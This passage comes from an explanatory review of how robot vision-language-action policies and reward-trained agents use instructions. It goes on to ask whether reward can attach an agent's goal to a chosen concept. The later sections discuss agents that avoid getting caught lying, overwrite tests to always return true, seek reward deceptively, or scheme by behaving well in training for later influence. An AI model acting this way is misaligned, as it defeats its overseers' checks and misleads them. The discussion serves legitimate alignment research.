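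A policy that can succeed without words may still use them when they are present. Lian and colleagues provide some evidence that policies do use them. They trained policies on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two large sets of real-robot demonstrations, and tested them in the SimplerEnv simulator. The policy trained without words succeeded almost 0% of the time, while an ordinary policy built on the same framework scored 55.2%, so the ordinary policy must have been using its instructions.

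LangForce trains two versions of the policy at once, one without access to the instruction. An extra training term favours internal action codes that let the network recover the instruction better than it could from the scene alone. LangForce scored 66.5% on SimplerEnv's four tasks without new demonstrations.

### A new instruction in a familiar scene

Giving a robot a different instruction is a more direct test than removing the instruction. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, which keeps the LIBERO scenes but pairs them with instructions for other feasible tasks. If training in a scene always involved one object, the test instruction might name an object that had only been in the background. Other tasks require several steps or involve objects that were absent from the policy's LIBERO training.

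They recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, whether the robot finished the requested task, and how often it did the old training task instead. The correction in the last two columns is a method they call Counterfactual Action Guidance.

| Policy | Touched requested object | Finished requested task | Finished old task | Finished requested task, corrected | Finished old task, corrected |
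|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% | 2.1% | 41.0% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% | 10.4% | 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

All three policies did the training task far more often than the requested one. Some failures could come from not knowing how to grasp an unfamiliar target, but that wouldn't explain why OpenVLA-OFT did the training task almost four times out of five. Removing the training task's target from the scenes of one suite doubled average success on the new instructions, from 20% to 40%, so the earlier results had understated the policies' ability to do the new tasks.

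The correction compares two predicted movements, one from the ordinary policy and one from a policy that receives no words. It then exaggerates the difference:

a_corrected = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without).

Suppose the vision-only policy would move the arm 10 cm to the left, and the instruction reduces this to 4 cm. With ω = 1.5, the value used for π0 and π0.5, the corrected movement is 1 cm to the left. With ω = 3, the value used for OpenVLA-OFT, it is 8 cm to the right. The correction exaggerates the instruction's effect on the prediction, so it changes nothing if the instruction has no effect.

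With the correction, π0.5 touched the requested object 46.3% of the time, up from 30.8%. It finished the old task 24.7 percentage points less often, but the new one only 8.5 points more often. The other two policies gained less than 2 points on the new tasks.

#### A few more demonstrations

Fang and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real robot arm. Each scene allowed three tasks, and the training data had 20 demonstrations of one task and few or none of the other two. In one experiment, they varied the number of demonstrations of those other two tasks, which involved taking the left or right of three identical cups, or putting a cup on a plate or in a basket. The middle columns give total successes in 40 trials. The last column gives the bound calculated from the mix of demonstrations in each scene.

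| Demonstrations of each neglected task | π0.5 | π0.5 with correction | Uncertainty about the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 22 | 30 | 0.82 bits |

Two demonstrations of each neglected task helped more than the correction alone. They also taught the robot the movements, so the gain may not come entirely from better use of the words. If three tasks were equally common, the uncertainty would be 1.58 bits.

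The pretrained policy did better with two objects it had never seen during this training. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with a cube and 6 of 10 with a basketball. In four of its five failures with the cube, it did the old task instead. Pretraining had evidently given π0.5 a concept of a cube, but the vision shortcut sometimes kept the policy from using it.

### Instructions that override what the robot sees

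A policy can depend heavily on an instruction and still use it wrongly. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six VLAs on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction. Five of the policies almost always went to where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

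This could still be the familiar vision shortcut, because the policies could also have inferred the old location from the scene. So Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same and asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies still went to the location from the scene's original task. π0, a variant called π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been in training, so they used a word like "butter" more to pick a location than to identify an object.

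Zhang and colleagues call this an *instruction shortcut*. It helps explain why π0 did so badly when Fang and colleagues removed its instructions. A policy that uses words to look up places depends on those words, even if it doesn't use them to find objects.

π0.5 had not lost the ability to locate things. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the network's attention from the bottle's name moved to the new location. But attention only shows where information might flow, so they blocked two routes by which the instruction could affect the movement. In the *grounding pathway*, the words first influence the network's processing of the image, and the action expert then reads the result. In the *direct pathway*, the action expert reads the words themselves.

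| π0.5 | Reached moved object, of 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29 |
| Grounding pathway blocked | 0 |
| Direct pathway blocked | 64 |

The unchanged score is 29 here rather than 42 because Zhang and colleagues excluded cases where the moved object landed in another task's training location. Blocking one pathway reduced correct reaches and blocking the other increased them, so general damage to the network can't explain the results. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the right object in 199 of 200 trials with its direct pathway blocked. It therefore hardly needed the remembered location in those scenes, and using that location was harmful once the object moved.

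Their correction adjusts the two effects separately. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in small steps, each with a predicted direction v. The correction replaces v with

v + a·v_g − b·v_d,

where v_g is the change in v due to the grounding pathway, v_d is the change due to the direct pathway, and a and b set the strength of each adjustment. On the LIBERO-PRO benchmark's test with swapped objects, this raised π0.5's success from 16.6% to 40.8% without any further training. Fang and colleagues' method exaggerates the whole effect of the instruction, which would include the pull towards the old address.

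The experiment is unusually direct evidence that a network can represent the right object and still act on something else. But the representation came mostly from π0.5's pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found that in the robot-pretrained versions of π0 and π0-FAST, attention from the object names no longer followed the objects, even before any training on LIBERO.

### Learning to move before learning the words

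Other methods change the training. In APT, Xu and colleagues first train the action expert on images and actions with the instructions hidden, while keeping the pretrained vision-language network fixed. The policy thus learns which movements are plausible in a scene. They then add the instructions and train the whole model together.

The method starts with a vision-only policy, even though it aims to fix a vision shortcut. The argument is that an action expert with random starting weights sends poor training signals back into the vision-language network and damages what it has learned about language. If the expert can already move sensibly, most of the remaining errors are ones that using the instruction can fix.

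LIBERO-PRO tests this in two ways, by swapping objects and by naming a new target in the same scene. The table shows success averaged over the benchmark's four suites.

| Policy | Objects swapped | New target named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA and π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT | 27% | 28% |

On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, π0.5 scored 96.9% and APT 96.1%, so almost none of these differences appear on the standard benchmark. LangForce scored higher than π0.5 with new targets but lower when objects moved. APT did reasonably well on both, although its average for new targets depends heavily on one suite, where it scored 62%, compared with 12% to 20% on the other three.

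Xu and colleagues also compared one-stage and two-stage training on a simulated pick-and-place task. Two-stage training raised success from 56% to 84% with unseen objects and from 66% to 92% with unseen containers. Avoiding the vision shortcut may not explain all of these gains. Each scene had four objects and two containers, with the target and destination chosen at random, so there were eight equally likely instructions. A policy therefore could not learn the task from the final training data without using the words. The shortcut could have formed earlier, during pretraining on large robot data sets, but a better-prepared action expert might also help for other reasons.

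On a real robot, APT handled unseen objects in 17 of 20 trials, and π0.5 did so in 11. When the container and surroundings were also new, APT scored 28 out of 40 and π0.5 scored 16.

Another comparison by Xu and colleagues includes RIPT-VLA, which trains a pretrained VLA further by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for completing the task. On reworded LIBERO instructions, RIPT-VLA scored 77.6%, the same as APT, while OpenVLA scored 81.0% without reinforcement learning. Rewording doesn't change the goal, so this comparison can't show whether reward helps a VLA pursue new goals.

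### Putting familiar tasks together

*ATOM-Bench* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested recombination on physical robots. It divided table-top tasks into movements, such as pouring, stacking and pushing, and ways of describing a target, such as by colour, size or number. Each of two robots had 15 training tasks that covered these parts one at a time, with 100 demonstrations per task. The test used 12 new tasks per robot that combined several parts. The study compared five policies over 2,700 trials, and π0.5 did best.

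| π0.5 | Single-arm robot | Two-arm robot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that practised one movement | 46.2% | 45.0% |
| Tasks that practised one kind of description | 94.3% | 71.4% |
| New combinations | 15.8% | 16.7% |

Wu and colleagues estimate how much of this failure comes from combining the parts. Their *Atomic Score* is the average score on the parts of a compound task, with credit for partial progress. They then calculate

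(Atomic Score − compound score) / (1 − compound score),

which gives the share of the failure that weak parts don't explain. For π0.5 on the single-arm robot, it was 73.7%.

This overstates the difficulty of combining the parts of a task. A robot has to get every part right, so its success rate on the whole task should be lower than its average on the parts, even if it combines them perfectly. If a task has one movement and two descriptions, and errors on each are independent, π0.5's single-arm scores give an expected success rate of 0.462 × 0.943 × 0.943, or about 41%. The actual 15.8% is still much lower, so weak parts probably don't explain everything, but the gap is smaller than the 73.7% suggests.

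Descriptions that used visible features such as colour and size were the easiest. Those that required counting or exclusion were harder, much as "not" was for the agents trained by reward.

#### Which combinations training has to include

ATOM-Bench trained the policies on the parts but on none of the test combinations. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how many combinations a policy needs in training in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*. Their simulated robot had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. They trained policies from scratch on demonstrations and gave each part of the instruction as a code instead of in English.

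The smallest training set that includes every object, container and button has four tasks: object 1 with container 1 and button 1, object 2 with container 2 and button 2, and so on. Policies trained on these four tasks did them well but failed almost completely on the rest. The codes for object 1 and container 1 always appeared together in the demonstrations, so either code could have come to control where the object went. Similarly, a nonsense word that is always paired with a black pencil could mean "black" or "pencil".

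Wang and colleagues then chose 16 tasks in which every pair of parts appears exactly once. There are 48 such pairs (16 object-container, 16 object-button and 16 container-button), and each task covers three. Policies trained on these tasks succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at the other 48 tasks. Training on all 64 tasks gave an overall success rate of 78.6%, so a well-chosen quarter of the combinations was enough. With smaller training sets too, policies generally did better on new tasks when more of the tasks' pairs had appeared in training.

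They also tested whether the policies trained on four tasks lacked the skills or failed to use them when needed. One extra demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised success on the neglected tasks from 0.4% to 54.7%. Policies trained from scratch on the same extra demonstrations did much worse, so the earlier training must have taught reusable skills. However, this is few-shot learning, since the extra demonstrations included the tested tasks.

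Covering the right pairs matters most when one part of an instruction changes the meaning of another. In a harder task, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named only the second container. To place the first object correctly, the policy had to look ahead in the instruction and avoid that container. Policies put both objects in the same container less often when training covered more pairings of the first object with the second container. Splitting the task into steps and showing the policy only the current step worked well for the button task but couldn't solve this one, because the policy can't tell from the first step alone which container to avoid.

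#### Combining constraints without moving a robot

Some failures on compound tasks may come from reasoning about the instruction rather than from movement. In *One Word, Different Action*, Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) tested this reasoning without requiring movement. They recorded situations with a real robot and described them in text to four language models, which had to choose objects or actions from a list. Each compound instruction was paired with matching simple ones. For example, "inspect exactly two objects, but not object 4" was paired with one test of counting and another of avoiding an object.

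The language model GLM-5 chose correctly for 99.4% of simple instructions and 94.9% of compound ones. The smaller Mistral-7B fell from 97.8% to 83.6%. Even when it had solved all the matching simple instructions, Mistral-7B solved only 61% of the compound tasks. Qwen2.5-7B solved every compound task whose matching simple instructions it had solved, but there can't have been many of these, since it solved only 5% of the tasks that combined excluding one object with avoiding another. Combining constraints can therefore be a problem even without cameras or motors, though it seems to be a much smaller one for a stronger language model than it was for the robots in ATOM-Bench.

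#### Two tasks in one instruction

APT's own compositional test combined two tasks that the robot could already do: putting items in a storage box and closing it, and picking up an object and placing it on a plate or similar target. APT and π0.5 each succeeded more than 80% of the time on either task alone, and all of the objects were familiar.

Both policies did well when given the instructions one after the other, even with changed verbs, changed nouns and objects borrowed from the other task. When a single instruction combined both tasks, π0.5 almost always failed, while APT continued to do well. π0.5 typically kept going with the first task and tried to put everything into the storage box. APT sometimes moved on before finishing the first task or confused the target with a similar-looking object. APT's success shows that a VLA can keep two familiar tasks apart within one instruction,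 but the test used only one pair of tasks, so it can't show how far that ability extends.

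## Does success on new combinations show that reward can be pointed at a concept?

The agent that Hill and colleagues trained could lift a helicopter on request, although it had only ever earned reward for finding one. It is tempting to conclude that a designer can use reward to give an agent a chosen goal. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. In training, the agent earned reward only if the thing it acted on had the properties that the instruction named.
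2. The agent also succeeds with combinations of words that never earned it a reward.
3. The best explanation of this success is that its choices depend on the named properties.
4. So reward can attach an agent's goal to a concept that the designer has chosen.

A *concept* here is something that applies to many cases, such as being red, not a list of objects that happened to bring reward.

Hill and colleagues make the narrower claim that the agent learns "general information about how word-like symbols compose" and how combinations of words affect what it should do. No alignment author appears to have drawn a conclusion about goals from instruction-following experiments, so the link between the two is an inference.

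The evidence for the second step is good for colours, shapes and simple verbs, but much weaker for "not", adverbs and relations between objects. Most of the disagreement is about the other steps.

### How reward gets into the agent

The first step describes the reward code, not the agent. It also requires the designer to vary the instruction independently of the scene, because otherwise the agent can infer the goal from what it sees and ignore the instruction.

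In actor-critic training, reward only sets how strongly an update encourages or discourages an action. Hill and colleagues' agent receives an image and an instruction as inputs, but not the reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that trained agents therefore don't seek reward by default. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, which Turner compares to chiselling. An agent that earns reward for picking up litter might end up with a rule such as "if there is litter in the middle of the view, grab it", which doesn't involve reward.

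If Turner is right, an agent's goal can be about red things rather than reward, as the argument requires. But his view also weakens the link between what the code checks and what the agent learns, because training can only strengthen computations that were active when reward arrived. If a glitch in a game would give an agent a million points for one exact sequence of 300 actions, but the agent never performs that sequence, training never reinforces it. Similarly, a reward that depends on redness strengthens a response to redness only if the network already has one. Langosco and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from their mazes and games, that optimizing a model for an objective doesn't guarantee that the model will pursue that objective rather than a proxy for it.

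### Rules that match the concept in every test

A long run of correct choices on held-out phrases can nearly rule out two alternatives to the claim that an agent's choices depend on both named properties. The agent may have memorised a list of phrases and be guessing on new ones, or it may be using only the colour word. Suppose it chooses correctly 20 times in a row in rooms with two objects, where the distractor shares the target's colour half the time and its shape otherwise. An agent that guessed would do this about once in a million attempts, and one that used only the colour word would do it 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰). An agent that used both words would always do it.

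Success on new combinations does not distinguish the compositional rule from another rule that picks the same object in every room. Both rules predict 20 successes out of 20, and with more trials they would both predict 2,000 out of 2,000.

An agent can pass a held-out test without learning the concept a word names, because the test recombines the properties that the words name and leaves everything else about the objects unchanged. If a simulator draws every helicopter from the same 3D model, an agent can recognise helicopters by the rotor or by a patch of grey texture. Either cue works as well for "lift a helicopter" in the test as for "find a helicopter" in training. Passing therefore shows that the agent treats "lift" and "helicopter" as separable parts, but not what it takes "helicopter" to refer to. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, an agent's apparent preference for a shape depended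 largely on which colour channel it used.

One can argue that a proxy that works in every combination should no longer be called a proxy. People also recognise helicopters by some set of features, and nobody concludes that they lack the concept. This seems right for the tested rooms, and testing more rooms makes an undetected error less likely. A rule that picks the wrong object in one room out of 1,000 would make no mistakes in a test of 1,000 rooms 37% of the time, but in a test of 5,000 rooms less than 1% of the time.

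These figures only cover rooms like those in the test. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) shows what can happen elsewhere, using agents that receive their goal as a target state instead of in words. When the experimenters made a patch of the environment match the network's internal representation of the goal, the agent often detoured into the patch, even on runs where it later reached the real goal. It also headed for the nearest region that resembled the goal in its representation when a shorter direct path was available. In an environment without such a patch, the agent would have appeared to be heading for its goal.

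A more capable agent can come up with plans that take it into situations its designers never tested. The agents in the 3D rooms could not repaint a ball or build a decoy. For an agent that could, it would matter far more whether its goal was "red" or "whatever activates the features that usually go with red".

The explanation may also apply only to the network that passed the test. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained model's behavior might not hold after retraining with another random seed. The third step is therefore reasonable as a claim that a particular agent's choices depend on something that tracks the named properties throughout the tested rooms. A broader claim would need tests with new 3D models, new lighting and many seeds.

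### Following an instruction or having a goal

Hill and colleagues give their agent the instruction at every time step, in both training and testing. The agent therefore never has to remember what it is looking for, or pursue it without being told to. It may have learned only to act on whatever string it currently receives, without having any goal of its own, such as finding a red ball.

That objection defeats a strong reading of the conclusion, that reward has given the agent a lasting goal. But on a weaker reading, reward, sometimes with the help of other training tasks, still connected the word "red" to red things well enough for the connection to work in new phrases. For some purposes this is the more useful result. Many designers want systems that follow their current instructions, and a system with a lasting desire for red balls would be a worse assistant than one that fetches them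 on request.

Hill and colleagues' collecting task provides a little evidence about agents that pursue a target without words. The agents without instructions usually kept to one type of object after their first success. But the target changed with every episode, so this shows a goal that lasts a few dozen steps at most.

The agents in the experiments by Langosco and colleagues and by Brown and Young received no instruction and had one goal throughout a stage of training. But their goals were much less precise, because training seldom required them to distinguish the intended feature from others that appeared with it. So the experiments that specify the concept most precisely use agents whose goals last only as long as the instruction, while those with more durable goals mostly left the concept vague. An experiment could in principle combine a durable goal with well-chosen distractors.

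### Whether there is a goal inside the network

Langosco and colleagues use "goal" for behaviour directed at something, which is enough to describe a test. The argument's conclusion seems to need more, since "attaching a goal" suggests that something in the network represents the goal and guides the agent's actions.

Behaviour alone can't easily show that reward has been pointed at a concept. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that an observer could in principle identify an agent's goal from behaviour alone if the observer had full information and could design the environments, and if the agent pursued its goal optimally and generalized perfectly to new environments. According to the paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. In the simulated rooms, the experimenter can design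 the environments, but the agents make mistakes and generalize imperfectly, so at least two of the conditions fail there too.

Any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of goals if each situation can have its own goal. An agent that memorised 20 phrases, for example, can be described as having 20 goals, each to touch a particular object on hearing a particular phrase. Attributing the single goal "go to what the words name" is useful only because it predicts behaviour in new cases that those 20 goals don't cover. Success on held-out combinations supports the attribution in this sense.

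*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes separating the syntactic properties of a goal representation from its semantic ones, a distinction borrowed from linguistics and logic. Roughly, syntax is the form of a representation and how its parts fit together, and semantics is what it is about. A held-out combination mainly tests whether the agent's representation has parts that recombine, while the "dax" test and the yellow-gem mazes test what the parts refer to. An agent could score perfectly on held-out combinations even if those parts refer to slightly the wrong things.

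Editing a network gives better evidence of what is inside it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that learned a box-pushing puzzle from reward, without a built-in planning method. The study trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect in the network's activity which squares the agent planned to cross and where it planned to push the boxes. In levels with a short and a long route to the boxes, the agent normally took the short one, but adding the probes' patterns to its network's activity could steer it onto the long one. These edits worked at every layer tested. Mini and colleagues likewise redirected a maze agent by changing a single value.

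Both studies show that networks trained only on reward can contain representations that guide what they do next. But a planned route is different from a goal, and neither study used instructions. Nobody has similarly shown that Hill and colleagues' agent contains a representation of "helicopter" that it uses when told to lift one.

Designers can also make the agent's goal visible. The model in *Mapping Instructions to Actions in 3D Environments with Visual Goal Prediction* (2018) first turns the instruction into a map of probable goal positions over the agent's observations, then generates actions. A person can inspect the map before the agent moves. It shows where the agent is going, but not whether redness, roundness or something else made that place the goal.

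### Concepts that no program can check

Even if every step of the argument holds for red balls, it may hold only because a program can easily check whether the agent has lifted one. The reward code can read the ball's color from the simulator and measure how high the agent lifts it. No comparable program exists for honesty or a person's interests.

This difficulty is central to *Reward Function Design* by Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning AI that would learn in a brain-like way. He points out that a reward function has to be executable code, while people usually describe the motivations they want in ordinary language. Such descriptions leave out the hard part, identifying which variables in a learned world model correspond to a human or to a human's desires.

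Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, and he thinks nearly all reward functions in the literature are of this kind. Under such a function, a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying. He argues that the agent will end up motivated to avoid getting caught, since sufficiently sneaky lies go unpunished. In the 3D rooms, the agent can't earn the reward without following the instruction, because there is no way to get a blue ball counted as red. If a camera or a human judge decided the reward, the agent could earn it by fooling them.

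#### Learning the checker

A designer can replace the program with a second network that learns from examples which outcomes satisfy an instruction, and use its judgments as the reward. This works for simple commands about blocks in a grid world. But the examples can be as ambiguous as the rewards were for "dax". The agent can also earn reward by exploiting the second network's mistakes. Byrnes describes a similar problem in a system that earns reward when its code passes a set of tests. The system can score highly by replacing the tests with a line that always returns "true".

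#### Rewarding only what can be checked

Another answer is to give reward where checking is possible and rely on generalization for the rest. The held-out results look most encouraging for this approach, since the agents acted correctly in cases where they had never received reward.

An argument from Byrnes limits this hope. He imagines an animal whose innate reward function penalises a spider in view but can't detect one hidden nearby. At first the animal may avoid hidden spiders too, because they resemble visible ones. But if it keeps learning, it will discover that hidden spiders bring no penalty and stop avoiding them. Closing its eyes would seem to solve the problem. Byrnes calls this generalization *downstream* of the reward signal, and he thinks it tends to be temporary. The alternative is generalization *upstream*, where the system that produces the reward learns to react to signs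 of a hidden spider, so the penalties continue.

The zero-shot tests all measure the downstream kind with learning switched off, so the agent cannot learn that lifting helicopters earns no reward. If Hill and colleagues had continued training it without rewarding those lifts, it would probably have stopped making them. Their result therefore shows how far the behaviour initially extends beyond the rewarded cases, but not how long it would last if training continued.

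Designers could stop the learning, as the experimenters did, but Byrnes sees dangers in both too much training and too little. Too much, which he calls *over-sculpting*, fits the agent's desires so closely to the reward function that the agent exploits every error in it. With too little, the desires depend on accidents of what the agent learned first and on how it extends its concepts to unfamiliar cases. He thinks human compassion avoids part of the problem because the brain updates its sense of what counts as a person mainly when people are present, but applies that sense even when they are absent. He doesn't claim to know how to build the equivalent in an agent.

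### Finding the concept without reward

Some alignment researchers would rather not rely on reward to select the concept. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* starts from what it calls the pointers problem, which is that human values depend on very abstract features of the world, while it is much easier to aim an AI at shallow functions of its sensor data. An advanced system's world model will presumably be far richer than LED-WM's and may already contain the right abstractions. If researchers could read the world model, they could define a target in terms of its concepts. They could then fine-tune the system towards that target, redirect its existing search for plans, or keep only the world model and train a new policy on it.

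The essay's case depends on world models being orderly enough to read, and the evidence for this is mixed by its own account. Researchers have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model talks about Rome when asked about the tower, but doesn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. A single, well-organised store of facts would connect the two in both directions. According to the essay, more capable systems will probably be better organised.

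*Finding Goals in the World Model* has a more specific plan. It assumes a system that learns its world model purely by predicting observations and chooses actions by an explicit search. One program would locate a particular person, the operator, inside the world model. Another would infer what the operator values, giving each candidate utility function U a weight proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well by U as the operator).

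K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. A candidate utility function gets more weight if it is simple and if the operator's behaviour does unusually well by it. Suppose two candidates are equally simple. Half of all random policies would do as well as the operator by the first, but only one in 1,000 would by the second. The second candidate then gets 500 times the weight of the first. The search would then look for actions that the inferred utility function ranks highly.

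The proposal lists serious doubts about its method. The method might pick out a chess program or a thermometer as a better "agent" than the human. People may not have anything close enough to a utility function. Nobody knows how to find all the computations that a neural network's world model is running. Parts of the system could also develop goals of their own, which one author came to regard as the main problem with the approach.

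The instruction-following experiments provide only indirect evidence about these plans. The watermelon test in XWORLD showed that behaviour trained with reward can use a concept that wasn't learned from reward, but Yu and colleagues had built the necessary link into the network. Anyone carrying out the world-model proposals would have to find the concept in a network that wasn't designed for that purpose.

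### Agents that know about their own training

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that highly capable systems trained by today's methods could learn to act deceptively to get more reward, and acquire internally represented goals that extend beyond the situations used in fine-tuning. The agents in the 3D rooms can't be evidence against this, because their networks are small, they have encountered only rooms and objects, and they have no information from which to learn that they are being trained.

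The *behavioural selection model*, a framework for predicting what will motivate an AI system, shows why this matters for the argument. It treats training as a process that gives more influence to whatever motivations lead to rewarded behaviour. Several quite different motivations can do equally well:

- A reward-seeker wants reward itself, or something very close to it in the chain of causes.
- A schemer wants some long-term outcome and behaves well in training so that it will have influence later.
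- A patchwork of narrow motivations, each active in its own situations, can add up to full reward.

The motivation the designer intended, "go to what the words name", does as well as the other three in the rooms, but only because the reward function there has no errors.

Success on held-out combinations is evidence against the patchwork, since narrow motivations for trained phrases give no guidance on a new one. It isn't evidence against the other two hypotheses. A reward-seeker that hears "black sphere" for the first time can work out that fetching the black sphere will be rewarded, and a schemer can work out that fetching it will keep the designers happy, so both would score 100%. If an agent understands its training, success on new combinations therefore can't support the hypothesis that it has the intended goal over these two, because all three predict that success.

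Defenders of the argument can reply that an agent may learn to fetch whatever the words name before it learns what reward is. By then it already earns nearly full reward, so its updates are small and unlikely to replace that goal. Brown and Young's agents kept preferences from earlier goals through all of a second stage of training. Turner's view also supports this reply. The reply is weaker for systems built on language models, whose pretraining text is full of descriptions of reinforcement learning, so they can represent reward before they have earned any.

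### An experiment to separate the readings

Removing or contradicting the instruction after training would distinguish an agent that only follows words from one with a lasting goal. Fang and colleagues ran a similar test on robots, but the robots had learned their policies from demonstrations. A version for agents trained with reward could have two stages.

In the first stage, the agent learns to follow colour-shape instructions with well-matched distractors, as in the earlier worked example. In one episode out of ten, the instruction is blank and any object earns reward. These episodes get the agent used to blank instructions, which might otherwise confuse it for reasons unrelated to goals. In the second stage, the instruction is always blank and only red objects earn reward. The distractors have the same shapes as the red objects, in all the other colours. Red spheres appear in neither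 stage.

The experimenter then switches off learning and puts the agent in rooms with a red sphere, a blue cube and a green prism.

| What the agent has learned | Choice with a blank instruction | Choice when told "blue cube" |
|---|---|---|
| To follow words, with no other goal | Any object | Blue cube |
| To follow words if there are any, and otherwise to seek red things | Red sphere | Blue cube |
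| To seek red things whatever the words | Red sphere | Red sphere |
| To follow words if there are any, and otherwise to seek the particular red objects that brought reward | Any object | Blue cube |

An agent that went for the red sphere in both tests might have a lasting goal, or it might have forgotten its words during the second stage. Testing it in rooms without red objects would help distinguish these possibilities, since an agent that still understood "blue cube" should go to the blue cube when no red object is present. A second group of agents could skip the first stage. If they extended "red" to spheres less reliably than the first group, that would suggest that the concept learned from instructions had helped reward establish the lasting goal. This comparison comes closest to testing the argument's conclusion directly.

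Experimenters need separate tests for proxies, with new 3D models and with reds that use the colour channels differently. The number of seeds also matters, because an experimenter would need about 300 training runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a pattern that arises in one run out of 100.

To test Byrnes's prediction, an experimenter could turn learning back on, stop rewarding red spheres while still rewarding other red objects, and measure how long the agent keeps choosing the spheres. A rapid decline would mean that the agent's goal included red spheres only until it learned that they no longer earned reward.

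None of this would reveal a reward-seeker, because a small agent can't understand an offer of more reward. If the agent were a language model, the experimenter could ask for the red ball and credibly add that the blue cube will earn more reward this time. A reward-seeker should take the cube, and an agent that follows instructions should bring the ball. A schemer would also bring the ball if it suspected a test, so choosing the ball would be evidence against reward-seeking but not against scheming.
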